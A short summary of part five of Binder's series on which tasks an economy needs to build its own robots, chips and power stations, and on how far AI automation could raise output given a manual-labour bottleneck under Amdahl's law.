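The fifth part of Binder's series estimates what kinds of tasks make up the occupations that an economy would need to keep building its own robots, chips and power stations. More than half of the tasks either would be unnecessary without human workers or can be done remotely, such as paperwork and coordination. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, and 8% involve reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33% need movement and manual dexterity. Half of that work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair,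 which is hard to automate because every breakdown is different.

By these figures, AI could take over about two-thirds of the tasks even without skilled robot hands, and human workers could do the rest under its direction. That might count as transforming most work. But if the manual third continued at its present speed, output per worker could rise only about threefold, by Amdahl's law. AI could raise this limit somewhat by organizing manual work better. Growing much further without more workers would require robots that could do the manual work, including repairing other robots.
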